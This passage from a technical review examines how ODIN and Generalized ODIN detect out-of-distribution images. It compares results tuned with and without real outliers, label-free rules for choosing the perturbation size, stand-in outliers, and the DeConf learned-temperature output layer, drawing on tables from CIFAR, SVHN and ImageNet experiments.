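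But with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, ODIN's average accuracy on high-dimensional images was below 80%. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready to use on such images. ODIN also did worse when the classifier had more classes, as it had in Liang and colleagues' own tests.

The same study therefore supports both the method and the criticism of its evaluation. ODIN still outperformed its competitors when the outliers changed, but it performed well below what its results on CIFAR-10 suggested. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as further confirmation of ODIN's performance, and in the same passage raises the concern that settings tuned on one outlier dataset may not suit others.

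Part of the difference comes from the threshold, δ. OD-test uses the tuning outliers to set δ as well as T and ε, whereas Liang and colleagues set δ from familiar images. Suppose that familiar images have scores between 5 and 8, noise has a score of 1 and unfamiliar photographs have a score of 4. Any threshold between 1 and 5 separates the familiar images from the noise perfectly. If tuning on noise sets the threshold at 3, the detector accepts every unfamiliar photograph, and its accuracy is 50%. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would be slightly above 5 and reject every unfamiliar photograph, for an accuracy of 97.5%.

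The scores separate the photographs equally well in both cases, and only the threshold differs. OD-test's accuracy figures thus combine errors from a poor score with errors from a badly placed threshold, and an operator can reduce the threshold errors by setting the threshold from familiar images. Shafaei and colleagues advise operators to tune on outliers that are as varied as possible.

### Sixteen dataset pairs, with and without tuning outliers

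*No True State-of-the-Art?* compares ODIN's performance with and without access to outliers. The researchers trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and drew outliers from seven datasets. They excluded three pairings of a dataset with itself and two in which many classes overlapped, which left 16 pairs of training and outlier datasets.

Without outliers to tune on, they fixed T at 1000 and ε at 0, which left only ODIN's temperature scaling. With outliers, they tried four temperatures and eleven values of ε between 0 and 0.2, and recorded the best AUROC for each pair. Liang and colleagues had at least tested on images they had not used for tuning, but here the chosen settings and the reported results came from the same evaluation. The tuned figures therefore show the best result the search found rather than what an operator could expect.

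The team also repeated everything with only 10% of the training images. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs ODIN had a higher AUROC than each of three other methods:

| Compared with | All training images, no outliers | All training images, tuned | 10% of images, no outliers | 10% of images, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 4 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
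| Pairwise OOD detection | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |

In the "tuned" columns, the Mahalanobis detector, which uses distances to class averages, received the same tuning as ODIN. The team's own method, pairwise OOD detection, compares an input's features with those of 20 training images from each class. The team did not tune this method or the baseline on outliers. With all the training images, tuning raised ODIN's wins over pairwise detection from four to eight. Tuning only one of two methods on the test outliers can therefore change which one appears better.

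ODIN beat the baseline on 14 pairs even without outliers, but only narrowly. Its advantage on those pairs was between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points. On a fifteenth pair, the CIFAR-10 network with photographs of celebrities' faces, it lost by 6.7 points. Averaged over all 16 pairs, the AUROCs were:

| Training images | Baseline | ODIN with T = 1000, ε = 0 | ODIN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.4% | 88.5% | 90.7% |
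| 10% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 84.6% |

In both rows, more than nine tenths of ODIN's average gain over the baseline depended on tuning with outliers.

The benefit of tuning varied widely. With all the training images, most of the benefit came from three pairs in which the network was trained on CIFAR-100. In those pairs, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2% on house numbers, from 83.1% to 90.1% on TinyImageNet and from 84.7% to 91.5% on LSUN. For the networks trained on house numbers, tuning never added more than 0.5 points.

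With less training data, ODIN could fail unless it was tuned on outliers. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on 10% of the images and tested on house numbers, the baseline had an AUROC of 60.5%. ODIN had an AUROC of 55.5% without outliers to tune on and 93.5% with them.

Untuned ODIN did less well on another measure in the same paper, the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. With all the training images, it beat the baseline on six pairs, did worse on eight and tied on two. Its 14 wins in AUROC therefore do not mean that it would be the better choice for a system that has to catch nearly all outliers.

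With all the training images, tuned ODIN did slightly worse than the baseline when the CIFAR-10 network was tested on CIFAR-100 images or celebrity faces. This is puzzling because the search included T = 1 with ε = 0, which should have matched the baseline. The discrepancy may arise because the published settings come from the last of several runs, while the scores are averages of three.

The network may matter as much as the tuning. On shrunk TinyImageNet images, tuned ODIN raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 98.5% for Liang and colleagues' DenseNet, but only from 90.0% to 90.8% for another team's ResNet-34, although both networks were trained on CIFAR-10. Both teams had access to outliers, so that access cannot explain the difference.

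### The perturbation size is the difficult setting

The temperature seems to need little tuning. In the tests with all the training images, the search selected T = 10 for nine of the 16 pairs and T = 1000 for only two, but using 1000 instead often made very little difference. For the CIFAR-10 network, the best settings for both CIFAR-100 images and house numbers were T = 10 and ε = 0. Fixing T at 1000 lowered the AUROC by 0.2 points for CIFAR-100 and left it unchanged for house numbers.

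The perturbation size ε is harder to choose because the best value depended on the outliers, even for a single network. The CIFAR-100 network did best with no perturbation when the outliers were CIFAR-10 or STL-10 images, but with ε = 0.01 when they were house numbers. An operator who tuned ε on CIFAR-10 images would therefore leave out perturbation, the step that helped most with house numbers.

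The best ε also depended on the amount of training data. Reducing the training set to 10% increased the best ε for 13 of the 16 pairs and left it unchanged for the other three. For the CIFAR-100 network and house numbers, it rose from 0.01 to 0.1.

The team examined this last case more closely by fixing T at 1000 and varying ε. The best ε for the network trained on all the images gave very poor results for the one trained on 10% of them, and vice versa. Both networks had the same design and faced the same outliers. Even someone with a perfect sample of the outliers would therefore have to repeat the tuning after retraining the network on a different amount of data.

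*No True State-of-the-Art?* warns that an arbitrary positive ε can make ODIN worse than the baseline, so its experiments omitted the perturbation when no outliers were available. According to the paper, there is no principled way to set ε without outliers, but Hsu and colleagues had already proposed choosing it using only in-distribution images, in a version of ODIN called ODIN*.

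## Choosing the settings without any outliers

Hsu and colleagues tuned a version of ODIN, called ODIN*, on familiar images alone. It uses one temperature and one perturbation size for each trained network, regardless of which outliers the network later receives.

They fixed T at 1000, following Liang and colleagues' finding that high temperatures generally work well. To choose ε, they proceeded as follows:

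1. They took a set of familiar validation images and six candidate values of ε: 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08.
2. For each value, they perturbed every image with ODIN's gradient step and added up the resulting scores.
3. They kept the value with the highest total.

In symbols, with $D_{val}$ for the validation images and $\tilde{x}$ for the perturbed version of x,

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{val}} S(\tilde{x};T)$$

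Each candidate is twice the one before it, so the search may overshoot the true maximum if it lies between two candidates. Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the selected value in that case, and report that this maintained or improved detection with several scores.

The search needs no class labels and doesn't compute TNR95 or any other measure of detection. It is also fast because it tries only six settings, whereas Liang and colleagues try 210 for each outlier dataset.

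At T = 1000, the expansion of the softmax score shows what the rule selects. For N classes,

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N^2 T}\,U_1$$

The total score is therefore highest at the step size ε that gives familiar images the largest average U₁, the mean gap between the top logit and the others. The rule selects this ε, beyond which higher-order terms start to lower that average.

### The assumption behind the rule

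A detector needs a wide gap between the scores of familiar images and those of outliers, and high scores alone do not guarantee one. Hsu and colleagues argue that an ε that raises familiar images' scores a lot should be enough to create the gap, because Liang and colleagues had observed that these scores tend to rise more than those of outliers. The rule does not check whether they do.

Consider again the familiar image whose U₁ rises by 2000ε − 500,000ε². Outlier A rises by 600ε − 50,000ε², as in the earlier example, and outlier B by 2200ε − 300,000ε². The table gives the rise in U₁ for each:

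| ε | Familiar image | Outlier A | Outlier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| 0.002 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.003 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 3.9 |

The familiar image's U₁ peaks at ε = 0.002 and gives no information about which outlier will come later, so a fine enough search would choose that value in either case. The choice is good for outlier A, where it widens the gap by 1.0, compared with 1.09 for the best possible ε. But it narrows the gap by 1.2 for outlier B, where no perturbation would be best.

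The patches cropped from LSUN were outliers like B for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. None of Hsu and colleagues' six candidate perturbation sizes is zero, so their rule always perturbs the input.

The total also gives every familiar image the same weight, whereas the threshold for TNR95 depends on the familiar images with the lowest scores. A step could produce the highest total by raising most scores while lowering the bottom 5%, which would lower the threshold and let more outliers through.

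Hsu and colleagues tested decomposed confidence, their learned replacement for the temperature, with and without the perturbation. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the perturbation raised one variant's AUROC from 91.8% to 95.9% on shrunk TinyImageNet images but lowered it from 93.6% to 93.2% on house numbers. The assumption therefore held well for TinyImageNet but failed slightly for house numbers.

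### ODIN* compared with tuned ODIN

Hsu and colleagues compared ODIN* with ODIN tuned on outliers from each test dataset, using results for the tuned version from Lee and colleagues. Both teams used a 100-layer DenseNet. The table gives TNR95, for which higher is better, along with each team's own baseline:

| Training data | Outliers | Baseline, Lee and colleagues | Tuned ODIN | Baseline, Hsu and colleagues | ODIN* |
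|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 58.9% | 92.4% | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 66.6% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 40.2% | 86.2% | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 17.6% | 42.6% | 22.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 16.7% | 41.2% | 23.7% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 26.7% | 70.6% | 18.9% | 35.3% |

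On CIFAR-10 with shrunk TinyImageNet images, TNR95 falls from 92.4% for tuned ODIN to 51.9% for ODIN*. On CIFAR-100 with the same outliers, it rises from 42.6% to 59.4%.

Neither difference isolates the benefit of tuning on outliers, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned results instead of tuning ODIN on their own networks. The two CIFAR-10 networks were equally accurate, at 95.2%, but their baselines on TinyImageNet, without ODIN, differ by 11.5 points.

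The searches also differed. Lee and colleagues tried four temperatures and eleven values of ε from 0 to 0.2. Their candidates included T = 1000 with ε = 0.005 and with ε = 0.01, which were also candidates for ODIN*. On a single network, settings tuned on the outliers should rarely score 17 points below settings tuned without them, unless the search without outliers includes a much better value that the other search lacks. The improvement on CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes more from differences between the networks or the code than from any advantage of ignoring outliers.

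Comparing each version with its own baseline partly corrects for differences between the networks. For the CIFAR-10 network and TinyImageNet, tuned ODIN gained 33.5 points over its baseline and ODIN* gained 4.5. For the CIFAR-100 network and house numbers, the gains were 43.9 and 16.4 points. These differences suggest that tuning on outliers helped a good deal in some cases. But ODIN*'s 51.9% is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 16 points, so retraining the same design could change the result substantially.

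### Where ODIN* did worse than the baseline

ODIN* did worst with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Hsu and colleagues' AUROCs for that network and for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, first for the baseline and then for ODIN*:

| Outliers | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 90.0% → 81.2% | 78.9% → 84.8% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 87.3% → 81.1% | 75.1% → 85.7% |
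| LSUN, cropped | 92.0% → 77.9% | 78.8% → 80.3% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 91.6% → 88.5% | 76.2% → 86.6% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 90.1% → 86.1% | 75.2% → 85.9% |
| House numbers | 87.7% → 63.9% | 75.1% → 80.2% |
| Uniform noise | 85.9% → 93.3% | 69.0% → 96.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.9% → 97.1% | 51.5% → 93.7% |

ODIN* improved on the baseline for every kind of outlier with CIFAR-100, but only for noise with CIFAR-10. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 had the same problem to a lesser degree, losing 0.8 to 3.9 points of AUROC on the five sets of objects and scenes.

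The candidate values may explain the contrast. Liang and colleagues selected ε values of at most 0.0016 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.0038 for those trained on CIFAR-100. If both teams measured ε on the same pixel scale, Hsu and colleagues' smallest candidate, 0.0025, suits CIFAR-100 but is too large for CIFAR-10 unless they halve it.

The temperature is a less likely cause, because in *No True State-of-the-Art?* fixing T at 1000 did not reduce the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on house numbers. ODIN can work on this pair of datasets, since Lee and colleagues' tuned version reached an AUROC of 96.7% with their ResNet-34, compared with 89.9% for the baseline.

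### Tuning and testing on the same familiar images

Macêdo and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the CIFAR validation images twice, once to choose ε and again as the familiar half of the test. They think this may have inflated the results. They argue that Hsu and colleagues should have taken the tuning images out of the training set, which would probably have reduced both classification accuracy and detection performance.

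Hsu and colleagues' description of their procedure confirms that they used the same images to choose ε and to test the detector. The rule picks the ε that gives these images high scores, and high scores on them then improve the test result. But the search chooses among only six values, so it has little room to overfit to thousands of images, and it would probably choose the same value on a fresh sample. The bias in ODIN*'s results is therefore likely to be small, and much smaller than the differences between training runs.

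ODIN* could also be tuned on a separate set of images without losing any training data. The search for ε needs no labels, so half of the test images could be used to choose ε and the other half for testing.

### Reusing published settings

Operators can avoid searching for ε by taking its value from earlier work. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) does this, running ODIN at T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014, because choosing ε on labeled outliers would contradict its label-free protocol.

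Liang and colleagues used outliers to find these values when they tuned a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, so the values are independent only of the new test data. The 2026 experiments apply 0.0014 to normalized pixel values, which makes the step smaller than theirs.

The choice of ε affected one of the paper's findings. On ImageNet, a rank correlation involving ODIN's scores shrank steadily as ε increased. It kept its sign at ε = 0.0014, but fell to almost zero (0.002) at the largest ε in the original method's range.

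Another fixed choice is to leave out the perturbation, which is safer when nothing is known about the outliers. For Liang and colleagues' DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone produced most of the improvement.

### Noise and scrambled images as stand-in outliers

ODIN's original search for settings can use artificial outliers instead of real ones. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, random noise worked well for CIFAR-10 but would have been unsuitable for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

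A more varied mixture appears in the work of Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* They studied classifiers that can assign several labels to one image, such as "dog" and "car". To choose ODIN's settings, they combined Gaussian and uniform noise with three kinds of altered familiar images:

- the pixel-by-pixel average of two images
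- the geometric mean of two images, which multiplies their pixel values and takes the square root
- an image cut into 16 equal patches and put back together in random order

They tried four temperatures and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004 to find the settings with the lowest FPR95 on this mixture. The test outliers were photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, such as dolphins and croissants.

The tuned ODIN turned out to be almost the same detector as the maximum logit score. With a DenseNet, the two had identical FPR95s on all three training datasets, at 43.5%, 45.1% and 56.5%. The form of the score explains how this can happen. In a multi-label classifier, each label has its own probability, which depends only on that label's logit:

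$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{\exp(f_i(\tilde{x})/T)}{1 + \exp(f_i(\tilde{x})/T)}$$

This value always increases with the top logit, so the temperature cannot change the ranking of inputs. Only the perturbation can, and the identical results imply that the search selected ε = 0 or a step with no visible effect. One of the few exceptions was a ResNet trained on MS-COCO, where ODIN lowered FPR95 on texture images from 14.6% to 12.2% but also lowered AUROC on the ImageNet photographs from 90.9% to 90.3%. Wang and colleagues did not tune ODIN on real outliers for comparison, so their results do not show whether tuning on the mixture missed a better setting.

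*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does make that comparison for another detector. It introduces LogitGap, which has one setting, a number of classes N. Choosing N with synthetic outliers derived from familiar data gave nearly the same value as choosing it with several real outlier datasets, and detection results were similar. But N seems easy to choose. The best values were 19 for 100 classes and 195 for 1,000, and using a fifth of the classes worked well throughout, whereas ε has no comparable rule of thumb.

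Stand-in outliers also have settings to choose. Mondal and colleagues found that results varied significantly with the strength of the noise used for tuning, and noted that earlier researchers presumably picked it by hand.

### Adversarial examples as stand-in outliers

Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN with adversarial examples as the outliers. They altered familiar images with the fast gradient sign method and chose the settings that best separated the originals from the altered versions. They also tuned ODIN on real outliers, using the same networks and candidate values, so their comparison isolates the effect of the tuning set much better than the comparison between ODIN* and tuned ODIN.

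The table gives the average TNR95 over three outlier datasets for each network:

| Network and training data | Baseline | ODIN tuned on the test outliers' dataset | ODIN tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.3% | 51.5% | 41.7% |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 75.4% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 40.9% | 77.6% | 60.0% |
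| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 19.8% | 52.5% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-34, house numbers | 77.2% | 79.7% | 78.9% |

Over all 18 tests, ODIN beat the baseline by an average of 23.8 points when its settings were tuned on real outliers and 12.7 points when they were tuned on adversarial examples. About half of the gain therefore depended on having real outliers for tuning.

The loss in performance varied widely between models and datasets. On shrunk TinyImageNet and LSUN images, the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 did slightly better with adversarial tuning. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, TNR95 fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the baseline's 20.3%. For the DenseNet trained on house numbers, the published results with adversarial tuning are identical to the baseline's, so the search probably selected T = 1 and ε = 0.

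Macêdo and colleagues consider tuning on adversarial examples more realistic than tuning on outliers, and they tune ODIN that way when comparing it with their own method. Their AUROCs for ODIN match Lee and colleagues' to the decimal, so they don't count as a second measurement.

### Training classes held out as mock outliers

Noise and adversarial examples look quite unlike a photograph of an unknown object. Mondal and colleagues get more realistic outliers from the training data itself, by withholding some of the classes. Their algorithm has five steps:

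1. Choose M classes at random to serve as mock outliers, and train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes. Repeat this with other random choices to get R networks.
2. For each network, draw K balanced tuning sets, each containing familiar images and images of the withheld classes.
3. Search for the detector settings φ with the highest average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets.
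4. Repeat for several values of M, test the selected settings on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the M with the best result.
5. Use the settings for that M with the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

The average in step 3 is

$$A(\varphi \mid M) = \frac{1}{RK}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{AUROC}_{r,k}(\varphi)$$

Averaging makes the result less dependent on which classes are withheld. If M, the number of withheld classes, is too small, the mock outliers have little variety, and if it is too large, the retrained networks differ too much from the one in use. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried withholding one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, which required training 50 extra networks. The same approach required 80 for CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that this could take too much computation for large models.

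They first showed that the usual practice of tuning on outliers is unreliable. When they tuned several detectors on different outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark, each detector's FPR95 varied enough to change which detector ranked best. A published ranking can therefore depend on the choice of tuning data, which is unrelated to the detectors.

They then tested their method on five detectors, all of which work with the network's internal activations. ODIN was not among them. ReAct caps large activations, ASH removes small ones, and KNN measures the distance to nearby training images. VRA and PLF reshape the activations with more flexible functions. The table shows how often tuning on withheld classes gave a higher AUROC than tuning on either Gaussian noise or adversarial examples, counted from the published scores:

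| Detector | Number of settings | CIFAR tests (of 12) | ImageNet tests (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| KNN | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The method helped most when there were many settings to choose. On CIFAR-100, PLF's average AUROC was 67.6% after tuning on noise, 80.1% after tuning on adversarial examples and 80.9% after tuning on withheld classes. With seven settings, a search on noise can find a combination that detects noise and little else. For KNN, the three averages were within 0.1 points, so its ten wins on CIFAR mean little. ODIN has only two settings, but its sensitivity to ε suggests that the tuning set can matter even when there are few settings.

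Mondal and colleagues expected that a detector tuned on outliers close to the training data would also recognize distant ones. Their comparison with real tuning outliers only partly supports this. On the two ImageNet training sets, tuning on withheld classes instead of real outliers raised the average AUROC for outliers similar to the training data in eight of ten cases, but lowered it for more distant outliers in all ten. The largest drop was for PLF on the full ImageNet, from 95.3% to 91.9%. Tuning on real outliers had an advantage on the distant test sets because the tuning images came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of those sets.

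Liang and colleagues' test with CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 gives some idea of how this procedure would work for ODIN, because it amounts to a single round with 20 of 100 classes withheld. For the DenseNet, the settings chosen using the withheld classes were close to the baseline, while detecting photographs of objects and scenes required a high temperature and a much larger ε. An operator who tuned ODIN on the withheld classes would have lost most of its improvement on shrunk TinyImageNet images. Averaging over many random choices of classes might lead to better settings, but the withheld classes would still resemble the training data much more closely than those photographs do.

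## Generalized ODIN's learned replacement for the temperature

Besides choosing ε from familiar images, Hsu and colleagues replaced ODIN's fixed temperature with a number that the network calculates for each input. The network learns to do this during ordinary training on labeled familiar images. They call this design decomposed confidence, or DeConf.

They start from what a softmax probability leaves out. A classifier that has seen only familiar images gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the input is familiar too. If $d_{in}$ stands for "the input is familiar", the definition of conditional probability gives

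$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

The softmax estimates the left side. The numerator on the right is the probability that the input is familiar and belongs to class y, and the denominator is the probability that it is familiar.

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 0.1 probability of being familiar and a 0.09 probability of being a familiar image of a cat. Dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives 0.9, so the classifier assigns 90% confidence to the cat class. Either 0.09 or 0.1 would have shown that the image is an outlier, but the classifier outputs only their quotient.

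A network could learn the numerator directly if its training data included examples labeled as outliers. Hsu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to learn the numerator or the denominator without such examples. They therefore built the division into the network, expecting that training would tend to split the confidence usefully between the two.

### A classifier with a division in its last layer

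In a DeConf network, each logit is a class score h divided by a number g that all the classes share:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Both depend on z, the list of features that enters the last layer. To compute g, the network takes a weighted sum of the features, optionally rescales it by batch normalization (BN), which speeds up training, and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$:

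$$g(x) = \sigma(\mathrm{BN}(w_g^\top z + b_g))$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. For h, Hsu and colleagues tried three ways of comparing the features with a list of learned weights $w_i$ for each class:

| Variant | Class score $h_i(x)$ | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| DeConf-I (inner product) | $w_i^\top z + b_i$ | any number |
| DeConf-E (Euclidean distance) | $-\lVert z - w_i \rVert^2$ | zero or below |
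| DeConf-C (cosine) | $w_i^\top z / (\lVert w_i \rVert \lVert z \rVert)$ | −1 to 1 |

The inner product is the ordinary last layer of a classifier. The cosine depends only on the angle between z and $w_i$, so doubling every feature leaves it unchanged.

Training uses the ordinary classification loss on the softmax of the logits $h_i/g$. To classify an image, the network picks the class with the largest h, which is also the class with the largest logit because g is positive. To detect outliers, it uses either the largest h, without dividing by g, or g as the score. Hsu and colleagues mostly used the largest h. An asterisk, as in DeConf-C\*, means they also applied ODIN's perturbation to that score, with ε chosen from familiar images.

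An invented example with three classes and the cosine version shows what leaving out the division can achieve:

| | Familiar image | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines h | 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 |
| g | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Logits h/g | 8, 3, 2 | 8, 3, 2 |
| Softmax score | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Largest h | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The two images have the same logits, so no fixed temperature can separate them, but a threshold of 0.6 on the largest h does.

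### How g compares with ODIN's temperature

In the softmax formula, g replaces the temperature T. ODIN applies one temperature to every input, and only after training, whereas a DeConf network uses g during training and its value varies with the input. Because g is less than 1, it widens the gaps between class scores, while ODIN's T = 1000 shrinks them.

Cosines need this widening because they only range from -1 to 1. If g were fixed at 1, the softmax score could never exceed 45% with ten classes or 7% with 100. With 100 classes, the network could not come close to fitting its training labels.

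Using the largest h also makes it possible to recognize an input whose scores are lower by the same amount for every class, because the largest h is then low. ODIN's temperature scaling cannot recognize such an input.

Hsu and colleagues accept that g can be viewed as a learned temperature, but argue that it is more than a scaling factor, because in many of their experiments g alone detected outliers much better than the baseline. They suggest that g may estimate $p(d_{in} \mid x)$, the probability that the input is in-distribution.

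### Why training need not produce these probabilities

The loss depends on h and g only through the logits h/g, so multiplying an input's class scores and its g by the same positive number does not change the loss. In the invented example, the familiar image would have the same loss with the outlier's values, which are cosines of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10 and a g of 0.05. The loss therefore does not favor the larger h for familiar images. Restricting h to cosines and g to values below 1 limits this rescaling but does not prevent it.

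The class scores also lack the properties of the probabilities they stand for. The joint probabilities $p(y, d_{in} \mid x)$, summed over all classes, must equal $p(d_{in} \mid x)$, but nothing constrains the values of h to sum to g. In DeConf-E they cannot, because h is never positive and g is always positive. The network also applies a softmax to the quotient, although in the identity the quotient is already the probability.

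Hsu and colleagues do not claim a guarantee. They argue that training favors the right tendency, which the derivative of the loss L with respect to g helps to examine. For an image with the correct label y,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{1}{g^2}\left(h_y - \sum_i S_i h_i\right)$$

The sum is the average class score, weighted by the network's probabilities $S_i$. When the correct class has the largest h, the derivative is positive, so training lowers g, which makes the network more confident. The derivative shrinks as the correct class's probability gets close to 1, because the average is then almost equal to $h_y$.

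This fits Hsu and colleagues' argument. Images in well-populated regions of the training data easily reach a high h, so training does little to shrink g. Images in sparse regions have a lower h, and training compensates by making g smaller. If outliers resemble images in sparse regions, they will have both a low h and a low g.

Misclassified images have the opposite effect. For example, an image with cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and a g of 0.1 has probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5% and a weighted average score of 0.571. If the first class is correct, the bracket equals 0.029 and training lowers g. If the second is correct, the bracket equals −0.071 and training raises g, which makes the network less confident in its wrong answer.

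Over many similar images, the two pressures cancel when the network's probabilities match how often each label is correct. By this reasoning, g acts as a separate calibration temperature for each kind of input and should be high for inputs the network often misclassifies. If outliers resemble those inputs, g will be higher for outliers than for familiar images, whereas a probability of familiarity should be lower for outliers.

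### Results with the perturbation

The main experiments used a 100-layer DenseNet and no outliers for training or tuning. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over three training runs, for networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Outliers | Baseline | ODIN\* | DeConf-I\* | DeConf-E\* | DeConf-C\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 79.0% | 90.5% | 84.4% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 76.4% | 91.1% | 81.2% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
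| LSUN, cropped | 78.6% | 89.9% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 95.3% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 78.2% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 76.8% | 91.6% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| House numbers | 78.1% | 85.6% | 89.7% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Uniform noise | 65.0% | 91.4% | 48.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.0% | 62.0% | 6.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

DeConf-C\* did best or tied for best in every row. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it rejected 93.3% of the shrunk TinyImageNet images, compared with 59.4% for ODIN\*. On house numbers it rejected 77.0%, more than the 70.6% that Lee and colleagues obtained with ODIN tuned on house numbers, but less than the 82.5% they obtained with their tuned Mahalanobis detector.

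The form of h mattered a lot on CIFAR-100. DeConf-I\* did worse than ODIN\* on six of the eight outlier sets, and it almost always gave Gaussian noise a higher score than familiar images. This may be because an inner product grows with the magnitude of the feature vector z, so an outlier with unusually large features can score high even if the direction of z matches no class well. The choice hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, where all three variants had AUROCs of at least 98.0% on every outlier set.

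With a ResNet-34, the cosine version no longer led. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and had to detect shrunk TinyImageNet images, DeConf-E\* reached an AUROC of 97.0%, against 95.9% for the cosine version. Hsu and colleagues recommend DeConf-C because it was the most robust across their tests, although it did not always come first. They also found that the DeConf variants need more training data than the Mahalanobis detector but outperform it when data are plentiful.

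### Separating the contributions of h and g

To measure the effect of the division alone, the team removed the perturbation and compared each variant with a "plain" version in which g was fixed at 1. The AUROCs for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 include these:

| Class score | Outliers | Plain (g = 1) | Score: largest h | Score: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 75.1% | 76.6% | 50.1% |
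| Inner product | House numbers | 75.1% | 89.6% | 87.9% |
| Inner product | Gaussian noise | 51.5% | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| Euclidean | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 72.0% | 95.5% | 46.6% |
| Euclidean | House numbers | 77.5% | 91.5% | 75.3% |
| Euclidean | Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Cosine | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 61.8% | 91.8% | 51.3% |
| Cosine | House numbers | 60.0% | 93.6% | 54.3% |
| Cosine | Gaussian noise | 23.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

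The plain inner product is the ordinary baseline. For distances and cosines, learning g made a large difference, even though the detector does not use g. The plain cosine version did worse than the baseline, probably because unscaled cosines cannot produce confident predictions in training.

Most of Generalized ODIN's gain came from the new output layer rather than the perturbation. With the same network on shrunk TinyImageNet images, ODIN\* had an AUROC of 85.7%, while DeConf-C reached 91.8% in a single forward pass without a perturbation.

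The results for g alone are strong evidence against reading it as a probability of familiarity. Across the three variants and eight outlier sets, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was below 50% in 13 of 24 cases, and in those cases outliers usually had a higher g than familiar images. The AUROC also varied widely between training runs. On shrunk TinyImageNet images, its standard deviation over three runs was between 9 and 15 points, depending on the variant.

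On easier training data, g worked as Hsu and colleagues had hoped, with an AUROC between 85% and 99% for the ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. They attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to overfitting, and tested this by training with strong dropout, which randomly removed 70% of the features entering h and g. This raised the AUROC of g on shrunk TinyImageNet images to between 75% and 78%. On the same images, dropout also improved the inner-product score from 76.6% to 83.8%, but lowered the cosine score from 91.8% to 87.0%.

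### Training mistakes as a source of information

*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, reads g in the opposite way. Its method, AbeT, uses Hsu and colleagues' cosines and learned temperature but combines them into a different score:

$$\log \sum_i \exp(h_i(x)/g(x))$$

The energy score on which AbeT is based would multiply this logarithm by the temperature, making the score rise with g. Without that factor, a higher g generally lowers the score. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, removing the factor reduced the average FPR95 over four outlier sets from 76.1% to 31.2%, which suggests outliers tended to have a higher g.

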